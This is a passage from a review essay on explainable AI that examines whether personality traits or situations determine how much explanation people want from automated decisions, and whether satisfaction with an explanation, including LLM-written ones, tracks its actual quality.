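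Researchers disagree in the same way about how need for closure affects people's view of AI. Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, cite earlier work in which people with a high need for closure had more negative attitudes to AI. They suggest that such people may see a chatbot as an unpredictable "black box" if they know little about AI, and that knowing how it works should calm them, which implies that they need more explanation. Spatola and colleagues expect such people to fall back on whatever explanation is familiar, such as treating a robot as if it had intentions, and so, by implication, to settle for less explanation.

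Spatola and colleagues showed 353 French speakers photographs of a robot doing everyday things and asked them to move a slider towards either a mechanical description or one that gave the robot a state of mind. They expected people with a higher need for closure to favour the mental description, because it is the familiar one, and people with a higher need for cognition to favour it less. Instead, people higher in either trait tended to favour it more. The correlations were 0.22 and 0.26 for need for cognition on the two parts of the test, and between 0.17 and 0.25 for the parts of need for closure.

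These associations are all small. They can't be explained only by some people agreeing with every statement, because people who said they disliked hard thinking chose the mental description less often. Choosing how to describe a robot isn't the same as judging an explanation of a loan. But if people who say they enjoy complex problems lean towards the mental description, which is the easier one, their questionnaire answers are an uncertain guide to which explanation will satisfy them.

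*Intolerance of uncertainty* is a concept from clinical research on worry. People with a high level of it are distressed that something bad could happen, however unlikely. A common 12-item questionnaire separately measures the wish to know what is coming and the tendency to be paralysed by not knowing. An applicant with a strong wish to know might keep asking the bank for details, while one who is paralysed by not knowing might be unable to decide whether to complain.

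Intolerance of uncertainty overlaps with discomfort with ambiguity, but it predicts a different point at which people stop seeking explanation. A definite answer, even a poor one, can relieve someone who needs closure. Someone who can't tolerate uncertainty may want a guarantee, and a credit model gives only probabilities. Their threshold is then close to 1, and a franker explanation may move them further from it, because learning the model's error rate gives them another reason to worry.

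### Problems with the questionnaires

Many of these scales partly measure the same thing. Frederick originally proposed the cognitive reflection test as a behavioural measure of need for cognition, and *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* finds that people who score higher on one tend to score higher on the other, and to have higher reasoning ability. If people high in need for cognition want longer explanations in an experiment, it could be because they enjoy thinking, are good at it, or are suspicious of easy answers.

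Except for the reflection test, the scales also rely on what people say about themselves, and most of us would like to believe that we decide rationally. *An examination of the general decision making style questionnaire*, which gave Scott and Bruce's scale to business students in the UK, found that their answers were generally consistent with one another and stable over time. This shows that people have a settled picture of how they decide, but the picture may be inaccurate. *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test* reports the view that the test's great advantage is that it measures how deeply people actually think, although it does so using puzzles.

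Psychologists built most of the scales for other purposes. UBC Sauder's *Decision Style Measures*, a catalogue of such tools, includes one for career choices. It also notes that researchers designed measures of the desire for knowledge or certainty to study motivated thinking, and later applied them to decisions. Most such decisions involve choosing among several options, whereas a refused applicant mainly has to judge whether to believe the reasons for a decision someone else has already made.

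### Watching when people stop

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by offering people information and observing when they stop taking it. In *Metacognition biases information seeking in assessing ambiguous news*, participants judged news items and could ask for more information about them. They asked 42 percent of the time on average, but this varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points, and about 17 percent never asked.

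Some of this variation correlates with personality. In *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty*, participants judged which of two flickering boxes contained more dots, and could then give up points for a second, clearer look. The second look always helped, but more dogmatic people chose it less often. In *Increased decision thresholds trigger extended information gathering across the compulsivity spectrum*, participants sampled from 25 squares of two colours to decide which colour was in the majority. More compulsive people wanted a bigger lead for one colour before answering. The researchers' "decision threshold" also depends on how burdensome people find it to keep sampling, so it doesn't purely measure how much confidence they want.

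*Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* separates these influences with a statistical model of each person's choices:

log-odds of asking = β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × cost

Here β₀ is a person's general willingness to ask, β₁ is how much their choice depends on their current confidence, and β₂ is how much it depends on the price. Two officers might both ask for reasons on half their files, but one has a high β₀ and asks whenever the price is low, while the other has a strongly negative β₁ and asks only when unsure. If need for cognition works by making effort less burdensome, it should show up in β₂. A trait that affects how much confidence people want should show up in how often they ask at a given level of confidence. Researchers can't separate these two effects with a questionnaire alone.

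Hausmann and Läge (2008), in *Sequential evidence accumulation in decision making*, come closest to measuring the sufficiency threshold. They gave people information about horse races, measured how confident each person wanted to be before betting, and found that this level could explain how much information the person acquired. This is the best evidence here that individual thresholds exist, although someone who wants to be nearly certain before betting on a horse may need much less certainty when judging a stranger's loan.

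## How much of the difference comes from the person and how much from the situation

If each person has their own threshold for how much explanation they need, someone who wants a lot for a loan refusal should also want more than most people do for a diagnosis or a film recommendation. The situation may also matter, or matter more, and the same person may accept one line about a film but demand two pages about a loan. Several research teams have looked for links between personality and reactions to automated decisions, and most of the links they found are weak. The situation often matters more, but hardly any of these studies measured how much explanation people wanted, so they leave personal thresholds largely untested.

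### Six explanations of one decision

Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, studied personality and situation together. They collected 839 responses from US adults in 2022 and analysed 698 of them. Participants answered questions about their decision-making style and then read one of six randomly assigned scenarios, in which an AI system refused a loan, predicted a late arrival, gave good or bad medical news, or made a welcome or unwelcome film recommendation.

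Everyone then read six explanations of the decision in their scenario. For a refused loan, the explanations differed as follows:

| Explanation | What it compares the applicant with | Reasons it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Nothing | All |
| Counterfactual | Himself in different circumstances | Only the decisive ones |
| Contrast with another person | Someone who got a loan | Only the decisive ones |
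| Contrast with the past | Himself when he got a loan before | Only the decisive ones |
| Brief similar case | Another refused applicant | Only the decisive ones |
| Full similar case | Another refused applicant | All |

Participants ranked the six explanations by how sufficient, understandable, useful and trustworthy they were, and by overall preference. Across all the scenarios, the complete explanation ranked first on every measure and the brief similar case ranked last. This favours fuller explanations. However, participants saw all six side by side, and Mueller and colleagues' hypothesis that people prefer complex explanations when they can compare them would predict the same result.

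People's ranking of the explanations changed with the scenario. After a loan refusal, people liked the complete explanation less than participants in the other scenarios did. They preferred the counterfactual and the contrast with a successful applicant. For bad medical news, the contrast with a healthier person did about as well as the complete explanation. For the late arrival, a contrast with the driver's usual journey also did about as well.

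All three decisions were unwelcome, but the counterfactual was a favourite only after the loan refusal. This may be because an applicant can change the application and try again, whereas a driver can do nothing about last night's snow. Ahn and Alikhani didn't test this. They had no scenario in which the system approved a loan, and they wrote only one text for each scenario, so the difference could also come from the wording.

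Participants' comments show that their tastes also differed. Fourteen wrote that they disliked being compared with others, and on average they ranked the counterfactual first. Another 17 liked being compared with people similar to themselves, and they ranked the full similar case first. These groups are small, but their preferences are nearly opposite, and no questionnaire about decision-making style measures how people feel about such comparisons.

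### From style to preference

Ahn and Alikhani used a path model to test whether style affected these preferences. A path model is a set of linked regressions that estimates how much one variable affects another, directly or through other variables. Style affected preferences mainly through what the researchers call engagement, which consists of *motivation* (feeling a need to think about the reasons), *opportunity* (feeling that one has the time) and *ability* (feeling that one knows enough).

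People who described themselves as more rational reported slightly more motivation (standardised coefficient 0.07), opportunity (0.12) and ability (0.07). People who described themselves as more avoidant reported less ability (−0.11). A coefficient of 0.12 means that when one variable rises by one standard deviation, the other rises by about an eighth of one. If nothing else were involved, a rational style would account for between 1 and 2 percent of the variation in opportunity, meaning how much time people felt they had.

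The effect on preferences is smaller still, because engagement itself had only small effects on them. For example, the coefficient from ability to finding the counterfactual understandable was −0.09. The effect of a rational style through this route is therefore 0.07 × −0.09, or about −0.006, and the effect of an avoidant style is about 0.01. (The paper's text describes people who felt more able as valuing the counterfactual more, although the printed coefficients are negative. The effect is tiny in either direction.)

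The scenarios didn't have large coefficients in this model either. For example, an unwelcome film recommendation raised preference for the contrast with the past by 0.12. How much people thought each explanation had improved their understanding influenced their rankings most, and this did not depend significantly on their style.

A more basic limitation of the study as a test of personal thresholds is that all the ratings came from rankings. Everyone assigns the same six ranks, so everyone's average is 3.5. Someone who finds all six explanations inadequate can give the same ranking as someone who would be happy with any of them. The data can show that rational people rank the complete explanation higher than others do, but not that they want more explanation before they feel sufficiently informed.

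Ahn and Alikhani also measured each style with a single statement, such as "I generally make snap decisions", rated on a five-point scale, which is a rough way to measure a habit. Since each participant saw only one scenario, the results don't show whether someone who preferred full detail about a diagnosis would also have preferred it about a film.

### The mixed record on need for cognition

Several experiments on need for cognition have produced inconsistent results. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, describe the main ones and add their own.

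In 2019, Millecamp and colleagues asked people to make a playlist with the help of a music recommender. Explanations made people with a low need for cognition more confident in their playlists and those with a high need less confident. Fernbach and colleagues found nearly the opposite with consumer products, where detail put off less reflective people. In a 2020 follow-up, Millecamp and colleagues found that need for cognition had no effect on how people perceived the explanations. They suggested that the results differed because people had to open the explanations in the first experiment, while in the second the explanations were always on the screen. The two experiments also measured different things, so the second doesn't exactly contradict the first.

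Buçinca and colleagues (2021) studied *cognitive forcing*, or designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its answer. Participants changed the ingredients of a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. Those with a high need for cognition generally did better, even though they trusted and liked the forcing designs less than ordinary explanations. Those with a low need for cognition found the task more demanding and the system more complicated.

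In a nutrition study, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) showed people an explanation without a recommendation. People with a high need for cognition learned more from this than people with a low need.

Cau and Spano suspected that need for cognition matters mostly when people have to ask for an explanation or make their own decision first. Gajos and Mamykina found a difference with a design that required neither, which Cau and Spano treat as an exception. But participants in that design got reasons without a recommendation, so they still had to draw the conclusion themselves. In every experiment that found a difference, then, users had to do some of the work. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where the explanation was already on the screen, the predicted interaction with need for cognition did not appear. If this pattern is real, the personality trait makes a difference only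 when the situation gives people something to decide about the explanation, such as whether to open it.

In Cau and Spano's experiment, 288 people approved or rejected loan applications. The AI was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. It was 83 percent accurate on test data, but the researchers chose the eight main cases so that it got three wrong. A third of the participants saw no explanation, and half of those had no AI. The rest saw one of four types of explanation: similar past applications, a chart of how much each factor counted, an if-then rule, or counterfactuals (changes to the application that would have changed the AI's decision).

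Among people who saw explanations, those with a high need for cognition were no more accurate than those with a low one. The estimated difference in log-odds was 0.03, with a standard error of 0.10, so the odds of a correct decision could plausibly be from 15 percent lower to 25 percent higher in the high-need group. The two groups also found the task about equally difficult.

Cau and Spano asked participants what had mattered most to their decisions. Both groups ranked the applicant's details first, the explanation second, and the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy third. The researchers had expected the group with a low need for cognition to rank the explanation last. However, when they split the same answers by the AI's confidence, the explanation never ranked above the other AI information. These results seem to conflict, so the ranking is weak evidence of how much people used the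 explanations.

The AI's confidence had a much clearer effect than personality. The odds that people agreed with the AI were more than three times as high when it was highly confident. High confidence also lowered the rated difficulty of a decision by 0.41, while a high need for cognition lowered it by a statistically insignificant 0.08. Every participant saw both confident and unconfident predictions, so the effect of confidence can't come from differences between people.

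The experiment also made the trait's effect harder to detect. Cau and Spano divided people at the median score, so someone just above the median counted the same as someone with the highest score. If scores follow a bell curve, this shrinks a correlation to about 80 percent of its true size, which reduces statistical power as much as losing over a third of the participants. More importantly, the explanation was always on the screen, and nobody had to choose how much of it to read. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that need for cognition makes little difference to the accuracy of loan decisions, but little evidence about who wants more explanation.

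### Dermatologists and their advice

Most of these experiments used people with little knowledge of the task. An exception is *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), a study of 223 dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years of experience, most of them recruited through a German professional association. Each dermatologist rated 24 sets of skin lesion images on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, saw an AI's rating, and could then change their own. The AI was wrong in five cases.

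The dermatologists mostly ignored the AI's advice. When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer 10 percent of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 86 percent of the time. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

Among the doctors Küper and colleagues studied, need for cognition predicted neither trust in the system nor how far they moved towards its advice. The published p-value for the second result implies a correlation of about 0.04, and correlations above roughly 0.17 are unlikely. This study tests the trait better than Cau and Spano's because it used the full range of scores and averaged each doctor's behaviour over many cases.

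Two other characteristics did predict reliance. Dermatologists who generally trusted technology trusted this system more and followed it more, while more experienced dermatologists did both less. Each additional year of experience lowered the weight of advice by about 0.001 through its effect on trust. A doctor with 30 more years of experience than a colleague would therefore give the advice about 0.03 less weight, when the average weight was only about 0.1.

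The AI gave these doctors a rating without reasons, so the result is evidence about whether people who like thinking rely on AI differently. It doesn't show whether they would have wanted to know why the AI rated a mole as malignant.

### Reflective people and specific reasons

The clearest link between a trait and a preference comes from *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021). The researchers used choice-based conjoint analysis, a market research method in which people repeatedly choose between two products that differ in several ways, and researchers work out how much each feature contributes to the choice. Here the products were explanations, which could be counterfactuals or rankings of the important factors, could mention three factors or six, and could describe the factors in specific or general terms.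 For example, an explanation of an advertisement could mention a particular basketball site or "sports websites".

In the first study, 216 people chose between explanations of targeted advertisements and between explanations of loan refusals. In the second, 960 people each considered one kind of decision, the approval or refusal of either a laptop loan or a mortgage. All of them took the cognitive reflection test.

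In every loan condition, people with higher reflection scores had a stronger preference for specific factors. Based on the published estimates for mortgage refusals, a typical person with an average score would choose the more specific of two otherwise identical explanations about 79 percent of the time. The figure is about 89 percent for someone one standard deviation above the average and about 64 percent for someone one standard deviation below, so even the less reflective people usually wanted specifics.

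Reflection scores did not predict whether people wanted six factors or three. Ramon and colleagues had expected deliberative people to want more factors, based on earlier research on websites and banner advertisements. Their results suggest that reflective people want more precision, but not necessarily more reasons. If a reflective applicant is dissatisfied with a bank's explanation, doubling the length of the list might therefore not help. He might prefer the bank to replace "your credit history" with the date of the payment he missed.

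The participants chose for an imaginary customer, not for themselves. Ramon and colleagues argue that this makes their estimates conservative, because people's own tastes only indirectly affect what they think others want. It is also possible that reflective people are simply better at working out which explanation would help a stranger.

### What changes when the situation does

Ramon and colleagues' first study is the only one of these in which the same people judged explanations in two settings. On average, they preferred general factors for advertisements and specific ones for loans, though their personalities were the same in both. Reflection scores were linked to a preference for specific factors only in the loan questions, so whether the trait mattered depended on the setting.

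#### *Unwelcome outcomes*

In the second study, people disliked counterfactuals when the loan was approved, giving them an average score between −0.9 and −1.0, where 0 is neutral among the formats. An approved applicant has little use for knowing what would have led to a refusal. After refusals, the scores were close to neutral, at −0.15 for the laptop loan and 0.02 for the mortgage, which fits Ahn and Alikhani's result for loan refusals. This change is roughly two to three times as large as the effect of one standard deviation in reflection scores on the preference for specific factors after a mortgage refusal, although the two aren't strictly comparable because they concern different features of an explanation.

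#### *Stakes*

The evidence on stakes is weaker. People clearly preferred six factors to three after a mortgage refusal, but had no significant preference after a laptop loan refusal. The margins of error for the two estimates overlap, though, and after approvals people preferred six factors whatever the size of the loan. Ahn and Alikhani found that people who read about a loan refusal or bad medical news felt a stronger need to investigate the reasons than people who read about films. The sufficiency principle predicts this stronger need, though feeling it is a step before reading more.

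#### *Expertise and AI literacy*

Knowledge belongs partly to the person and partly to the situation, because it concerns a particular task and can change with training. A dermatologist who barely glances at an AI's opinion about a mole may want every detail when a bank refuses her a mortgage. In Ahn and Alikhani's survey, people felt less able to make sense of medical information than of almost any other kind, and people with more education found the complete explanation easier to understand. In the loan study by Schoeffer and colleagues, people's assessment of their own AI literacy affected how well informed they felt.

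Expertise can also change what people do when they are unsure. In earlier research on child welfare, Cheng and Chouldechova found that less experienced caseworkers followed an algorithm's risk scores more closely, while senior ones tended to investigate further themselves. A senior loan officer might therefore skip the explanation and call the applicant's employer. Measuring only how much of the explanation she read would underestimate how much information she needed.

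#### *A strong prior hunch*

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of how people's reading of explanations changes from one case to the next. In the study, 26 people thought aloud while they judged either whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or, from a short biography, what job someone had. An AI gave its own answer and an explanation, which showed either how much each feature counted or two similar cases from the training data.

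People with a strong hunch gave the AI's output little weight. One participant, who knew something about truck driving, thought the AI had underestimated a driver's income and said he would ignore it. When a strong hunch agreed with the AI's answer, people decided quickly and sometimes didn't look at the explanation at all. When they had only a weak hunch, they examined the explanation closely for signs that the AI was wrong. If they found none, or couldn't understand the explanation, they usually followed the AI.

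This matches the stopping model, since people with a strong hunch that agrees with the advice need little more convincing. But when a strong hunch contradicted the AI, people did not reliably study the AI's reasons, because some were already confident enough to overrule it. An officer surprised by a refusal may therefore read more or not read at all, depending on how sure she was beforehand.

Hunches about the outcome can also determine which reasons people find sufficient. In Ahn and Alikhani's loan scenario, 17 comments mentioned employment as a critical factor and 17 mentioned income. One participant wrote that unemployment was the main problem and that "There is no other reason that matters." Such a person would probably find one sentence about employment sufficient, but not a full page that left it out.

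The layout of the explanation also mattered. When Chen and colleagues highlighted the words in a biography that had influenced the AI, some people read only the highlights, and one complained that the colours made them think less. When similar cases were displayed separately, people could form their own view before looking at them. A count of how often someone studied the explanation would therefore vary with where it appeared on the screen, even for the same person.

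Chen and colleagues designed the study to find out how people reason, and 26 participants are too few to measure how common each pattern of reasoning is. Most of them had experience with machine learning, and nearly three quarters had graduate degrees. The researchers found no significant effect of their backgrounds, but a sample this small and uniform was unlikely to reveal one. The study does show that the same person can skip an explanation in one case and read it closely in the next.

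### Weak traits or weak tests

The evidence is good enough to say that need for cognition poorly predicts how accurately people decide with an AI's help and how far they follow it. Two of the better experiments found almost no relationship, and the earlier positive results depended on particular study designs. A bank that gave its officers the need for cognition questionnaire and sent longer explanations to the high scorers would have no good reason to expect better decisions.

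These studies hardly address the separate question of whether personality predicts how much explanation people want. Ahn and Alikhani collected rankings, Cau and Spano showed everything on the screen, and Küper and colleagues gave the doctors no explanations to read. Ramon and colleagues come closest, since their participants chose between three factors and six. But that is a narrow range, and someone who prefers six might still have stopped reading after two.

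Poor measurement also makes real links look smaller. If a questionnaire and an outcome are both unreliable, the correlation between them will on average be

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of questionnaire × reliability of outcome).

Reliability runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no random error). In an invented example, the true correlation between a rational style and how much people read is 0.3. A single question about style might have a reliability of 0.5, and the amount someone reads about one decision might have a reliability of 0.4 as a measure of how much they usually read. Researchers would then expect to observe a correlation of about 0.13, and would need around 430 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

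Measuring six decisions per person instead of one would raise the reliability of the outcome from 0.4 to 0.8. With a longer questionnaire (reliability 0.8) as well, the expected correlation would be 0.24, and about 135 people would be enough. Some of the small coefficients for decision-making style could therefore understate moderate effects. They could also be exaggerated, because people who like to present themselves as logical may claim both a rational style and a strong wish to investigate.

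People may have stable thresholds even if those thresholds are only weakly linked to their questionnaire answers. The thresholds that Hausmann and Läge measured in their betting experiment may reflect lasting differences between people that no general question about snap decisions or complex problems would detect.

On present evidence, the situation probably matters more than the standard personality traits, especially for the kind of explanation people want. The evidence does not yet show that the situation matters more than the person, because personality scales are only one way of describing people, and most of these experiments did not observe the same person in enough situations to find out what stays constant.

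### An experiment that would decide it

To separate the person from the situation, researchers would have to give the same people several different decisions and let them choose when to stop reading. The invented results below show why one decision per person is not enough. Each number is how many pieces of explanation a person opened.

| | Film recommendation | Loan approval | Loan refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
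| Person A | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Person B | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Person C | 5 | 3 | 4 |

A and B both read five more pieces of explanation for the loan refusal than for the film recommendation, and B reads two more than A in both cases. For these two, the effects of the person and the situation add together. C, however, reads the most of the three about the film recommendation and the least about the loan refusal, so researchers who each tested only one situation would reach opposite conclusions about how keen a reader C is.

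With enough people and decisions, researchers can divide the variation in reading into four parts: how much people differ on average, how much decisions differ on average, how differently particular people respond to particular decisions, and chance. They can separate the last two only if each person sees more than one decision of each kind.

A suitable experiment might start with full questionnaires on decision-making style, need for cognition and reflection. Participants would complete these at least a week before the main task, so that they don't describe themselves to match what they have just done. They would then judge a dozen or more automated decisions. For each one, they would state what outcome they expected and how sure they were, then open the explanation one piece at a time while the computer recorded when they stopped. The pieces would have to be similar in length and arrive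 in a fixed order. Otherwise, one person's third piece might be much more useful than another's.

The researchers would vary the stakes, whether the outcome was welcome, and whether the participant expected it. Some decisions should affect the participants themselves. For example, the system could use their earlier answers to decide whether they get a cash bonus. Some decisions should also contain errors that a careful reader could find, to show whether the people who read longest were better at finding them.

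Repeating the experiment a few weeks later with new decisions would help. If the same people read most both times, whatever the decision, personal thresholds are real. If the questionnaires also predict who those people are, psychologists already have a usable way to measure the thresholds. If people's ranking by how much they read stays roughly the same but the questionnaires don't predict it, how much users read of the first few explanations would be a better guide to their thresholds than questions about their personalities. If the ranking changes completely from one kind of decision to another, people have no general threshold, and it makes sense to ask only how much explanation someone needs for a particular decision.

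## Whether feeling satisfied shows that an explanation is good enough

People stop reading explanations at different points, but most stop because they feel they have read enough. Whether they should then trust the system depends on how reliable that feeling is. A reliabilist would judge this by comparing how often good explanations satisfy people with how often bad ones do.

### The case for trusting the feeling

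People know better than anyone else what they want an explanation for. If the man with the home loan only wanted to know whether to ask for a shorter term, he would be right to feel that he knew enough, even if a researcher's test showed that he knew almost nothing about the bank's eleven factors.

People can also recognise a bad explanation to some extent. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, asked 259 people to rate explanations of scientific findings from −3 to 3. One finding was that male anole lizards bob their heads more when another male is nearby. The good explanation was that males defend their territory in the mating season and that bobbing is a sign of aggression. The bad one was that males commonly bob their heads in the mating season, which doesn't explain why they do it more near another male. The good and bad versions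 were about the same length, and experts had confirmed that the bad ones explained nothing. Across all the findings, good explanations averaged 1.76 and bad ones 0.53.

In *Motivated to learn*, Liquin and Lombrozo (2022) tested whether people learn more from explanations they find more satisfying. In one of their five studies, 320 people rated textbook explanations, such as why the angle of the sun affects the seasons, and later wrote out two of them from memory. Their versions were more faithful for explanations they had found more satisfying, but the link was weak (a standardised coefficient of 0.12).

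Satisfaction doesn't seem to end people's curiosity either. In another of the studies, with 396 people, those who found an explanation more satisfying were more curious about related questions. Reading the answer made people less curious about the original question, but the drop was no larger for those who found the answer more satisfying. This counts against the stopping model, because if satisfaction were simply a signal to stop, the most satisfied readers should have lost the most curiosity. A loan officer who is satisfied with one reason may therefore still ask a useful question about it.

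### Learning and the feeling of having learned

However, when Liquin and Lombrozo gave the 396 people four multiple-choice questions about what they had read, their scores were unrelated to how satisfied they had been or how much they thought they had learned. The test was crude, because two of the questions concerned irrelevant details and the researchers didn't measure what people knew beforehand. Satisfaction did rise with how much people *thought* they had learned in every study that measured both.

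Irrelevant detail can make an explanation feel more satisfying. Half of the participants in the experiment by Hopkins and colleagues read versions that included a fact from a more basic science. The lizard explanations, for example, mentioned that aggressive behaviour goes with raised testosterone. Experts confirmed that these facts explained nothing further, but adding them raised the average rating from 1.04 to 1.26. Among participants from an online panel, ratings of bad explanations rose the most, from 0.52 to 0.99. The effect was clearest when neuroscience was added to explanations of psychological findings, but adding psychology to social science explanations lowered the ratings.

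Liquin and Lombrozo reused some of these explanations with 525 people. The extra facts again made people more satisfied and made them think they had learned more about the question, but didn't help them remember the explanation. Once the researchers accounted for how much people thought they had learned, the facts had no further effect on satisfaction. So people were more satisfied because they believed the technical language answered the question, not simply because they liked how it sounded.

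In the same study, satisfaction was related to memory only when the explanation was good. When it was circular or irrelevant, satisfied people remembered it no better than others did. This is a problem for anyone relying on the feeling to protect them from bad explanations.

In the last study, 204 people took a fake test that supposedly predicted which explanations would suit them. The researchers then labelled explanations at random. People were about a quarter of a standard deviation more satisfied with explanations labelled "high learning" than with those labelled "low learning". In a second group, labels that predicted high satisfaction made people think they had learned more. The effects were larger among people who believed in the test. A bank could presumably make the same letter more satisfying by telling each applicant that it had chosen the wording to suit them.

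### The illusion of explanatory depth

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, write out step by step how the devices work, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower, probably because people had at first mistaken knowing what a device does for knowing how it works.

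Satisfaction scales usually collect only the first of these ratings. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion in people without technical training, 40 in moderated sessions and 107 online. Participants used a system that predicts whether borrowers will default, and saw local explanations based on SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the factors behind it. They formed a picture of the whole model's behavior from these explanations, but felt they understood it less well after the researchers examined their understanding. A loan officer who has read many such explanations may feel the same confidence, and lose it when a colleague asks what the system would do with a self-employed applicant.

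### Reasons without content

An explanation can satisfy people even if it contains no reason. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone ask to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. Sometimes the person gave no reason, sometimes a real one (being in a rush), and sometimes an empty one (having to make copies). The empty reason worked about as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was larger. People presumably listened more carefully when they had more to lose, as the sufficiency principle predicts.

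Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea in 2019, in a small laboratory study of an app that recommends food. People who got empty explanations of the recommendations reported about as much trust as people who got real ones. But choosing dinner is also a small matter, and a mortgage applicant might examine an empty reason for a refusal more closely.

The odds calculation shows why an empty reason should not change an officer's confidence. Suppose the bank's system attaches the sentence "This applicant meets our lending criteria" to every approval it recommends. The sentence is equally likely to appear whether the advice is right or wrong, so an officer who starts at 0.70 should still be at 0.70 after reading it. If the officer finds it mildly reassuring and multiplies the odds by 1.2, four such sentences will bring them to 0.83. That is above the threshold of 0.80 for the secured loan,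 but the real probability is still 0.70, so approving it loses 0.5 on average. An officer who lets each sentence double the odds will reach 0.97 and approve the unsecured loan, for an average loss of 5, while feeling exactly as confident as a colleague who has checked four good pieces of evidence.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, came close to testing this directly. They showed 179 people answers from language models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They varied how certain the model said it was (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and the length of the text (about 9 words, a few dozen or up to about 115). Each question appeared about equally often in every version, so "I am sure" was no more likely to accompany a right answer than a wrong one. People were still much more confident in answers that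 included it. Longer explanations also raised confidence, but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that someone rated a right answer higher than a wrong one was 54 percent with the longest explanations and 57 percent with the shortest texts, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Participants could not have known that the wording was uninformative, and it is usually sensible to give some weight to a speaker who claims to be sure. To see what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal estimate of its chance of being right, the researchers also analyzed only the responses in which the two happened to agree. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in those responses. The models tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o) are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

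### True information about an unfair model

True information can mislead people when it is useless for their purpose. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that uses only race and gender to predict who will pass the bar exam, which most US law graduates must pass before they can practise. It predicts that every Black man will fail and that everyone else will pass. Most candidates in the data did pass, so predicting a pass for everybody would be right 94.8 percent of the time. The model is right 93.7 percent of the time, which sounds impressive only without that comparison.

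The researchers asked 83 people to judge whether eight candidates would pass. Everyone saw each candidate's details, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed it. A second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. A third group saw all of this, along with charts comparing the candidate's scores with other people's and short profiles of three similar candidates. All the information was true.

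The third group agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, against 69.5 percent for the other two. They also accepted more of its errors (89.3 percent, against 75.3 percent). They were more satisfied with the explanation (scoring 34.2 against 26.4) and trusted the model more than the first group did (25.3 against 16.8). The accuracy statistics alone made no significant difference to trust or satisfaction.

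The charts and profiles came from the data about candidates and did not depend on the model. A perfectly fair model trained on the same data would have had the same charts and profiles beside its predictions, so they gave no evidence of whether this model was fair. The profiles also made the discrimination harder to notice, because they showed how similar candidates had actually done in the exam instead of what the model would have predicted for them.

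The effect on people's judgments of fairness is less certain. The researchers asked four questions about fairness, and only the answers about race differed significantly between groups. The first group rated racial fairness 3.9 out of 7 on average, and the other groups rated it 4.8. But 12 of the 28 people in the first group commented on a problem with race or gender, and eight mentioned that important information was missing. Both kinds of comment were less common in the groups that had more to read, so people with little information seem to have been more aware of how little they knew.

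Nobody in any group fully worked out what the model was doing, and only three people came close. The explanations left out the one fact that mattered, which could seem unfair, but applicants are in the same position whenever a bank chooses what to put in its letter. A more serious limitation is that each group had fewer than 30 people, so the true effects could be much smaller or larger.

### Explanations from language models

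Language models make the problem worse because they can write a plausible case for almost any answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes a study that gave 125 people eight hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The problems came with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow an argument but usually couldn't solve the problem. They earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

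One group of 25 saw only the answers. A second also saw the model's *reasoning trace*, the long working text it generates before answering. A third saw a summary of the trace, closer to what the large AI companies show their users. A fourth saw an argument that the answer was right, which another model had written afterwards, and a fifth saw arguments for and against.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found the explanation helpful | Answer was right when they found it helpful |
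|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | – | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 57% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 64% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 83% | 51% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 72% | 53% |

The last column is not in the paper, but it follows from the published percentages. When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 86.7 percent of the answers, and 43.9 percent of those were wrong. So 48.6 percent of all answers in this category were both right and accepted. People judged 55.8 percent of the answers correctly, so another 7.2 percent were wrong answers that they rejected. The remaining 6.1 percent were right but rejected, which means about 55 percent of the answers were right in total.

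Half of the answers in the experiment were right, so people could infer almost nothing about whether an answer was right from finding its explanation helpful. They found the one-sided argument helpful most often, but it was the least informative on this point. "Helpful" here meant that the explanation helped people understand how the AI reached its answer, and they can't have learned much about that from an argument another model wrote afterwards.

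Wrongly accepting an answer was no worse here than wrongly rejecting one, so the threshold for accepting was 50 percent, and an answer that was 55 percent likely to be right was still worth accepting. A loan officer who needs to be 80 or 95 percent sure would gain very little from the same feeling of satisfaction.

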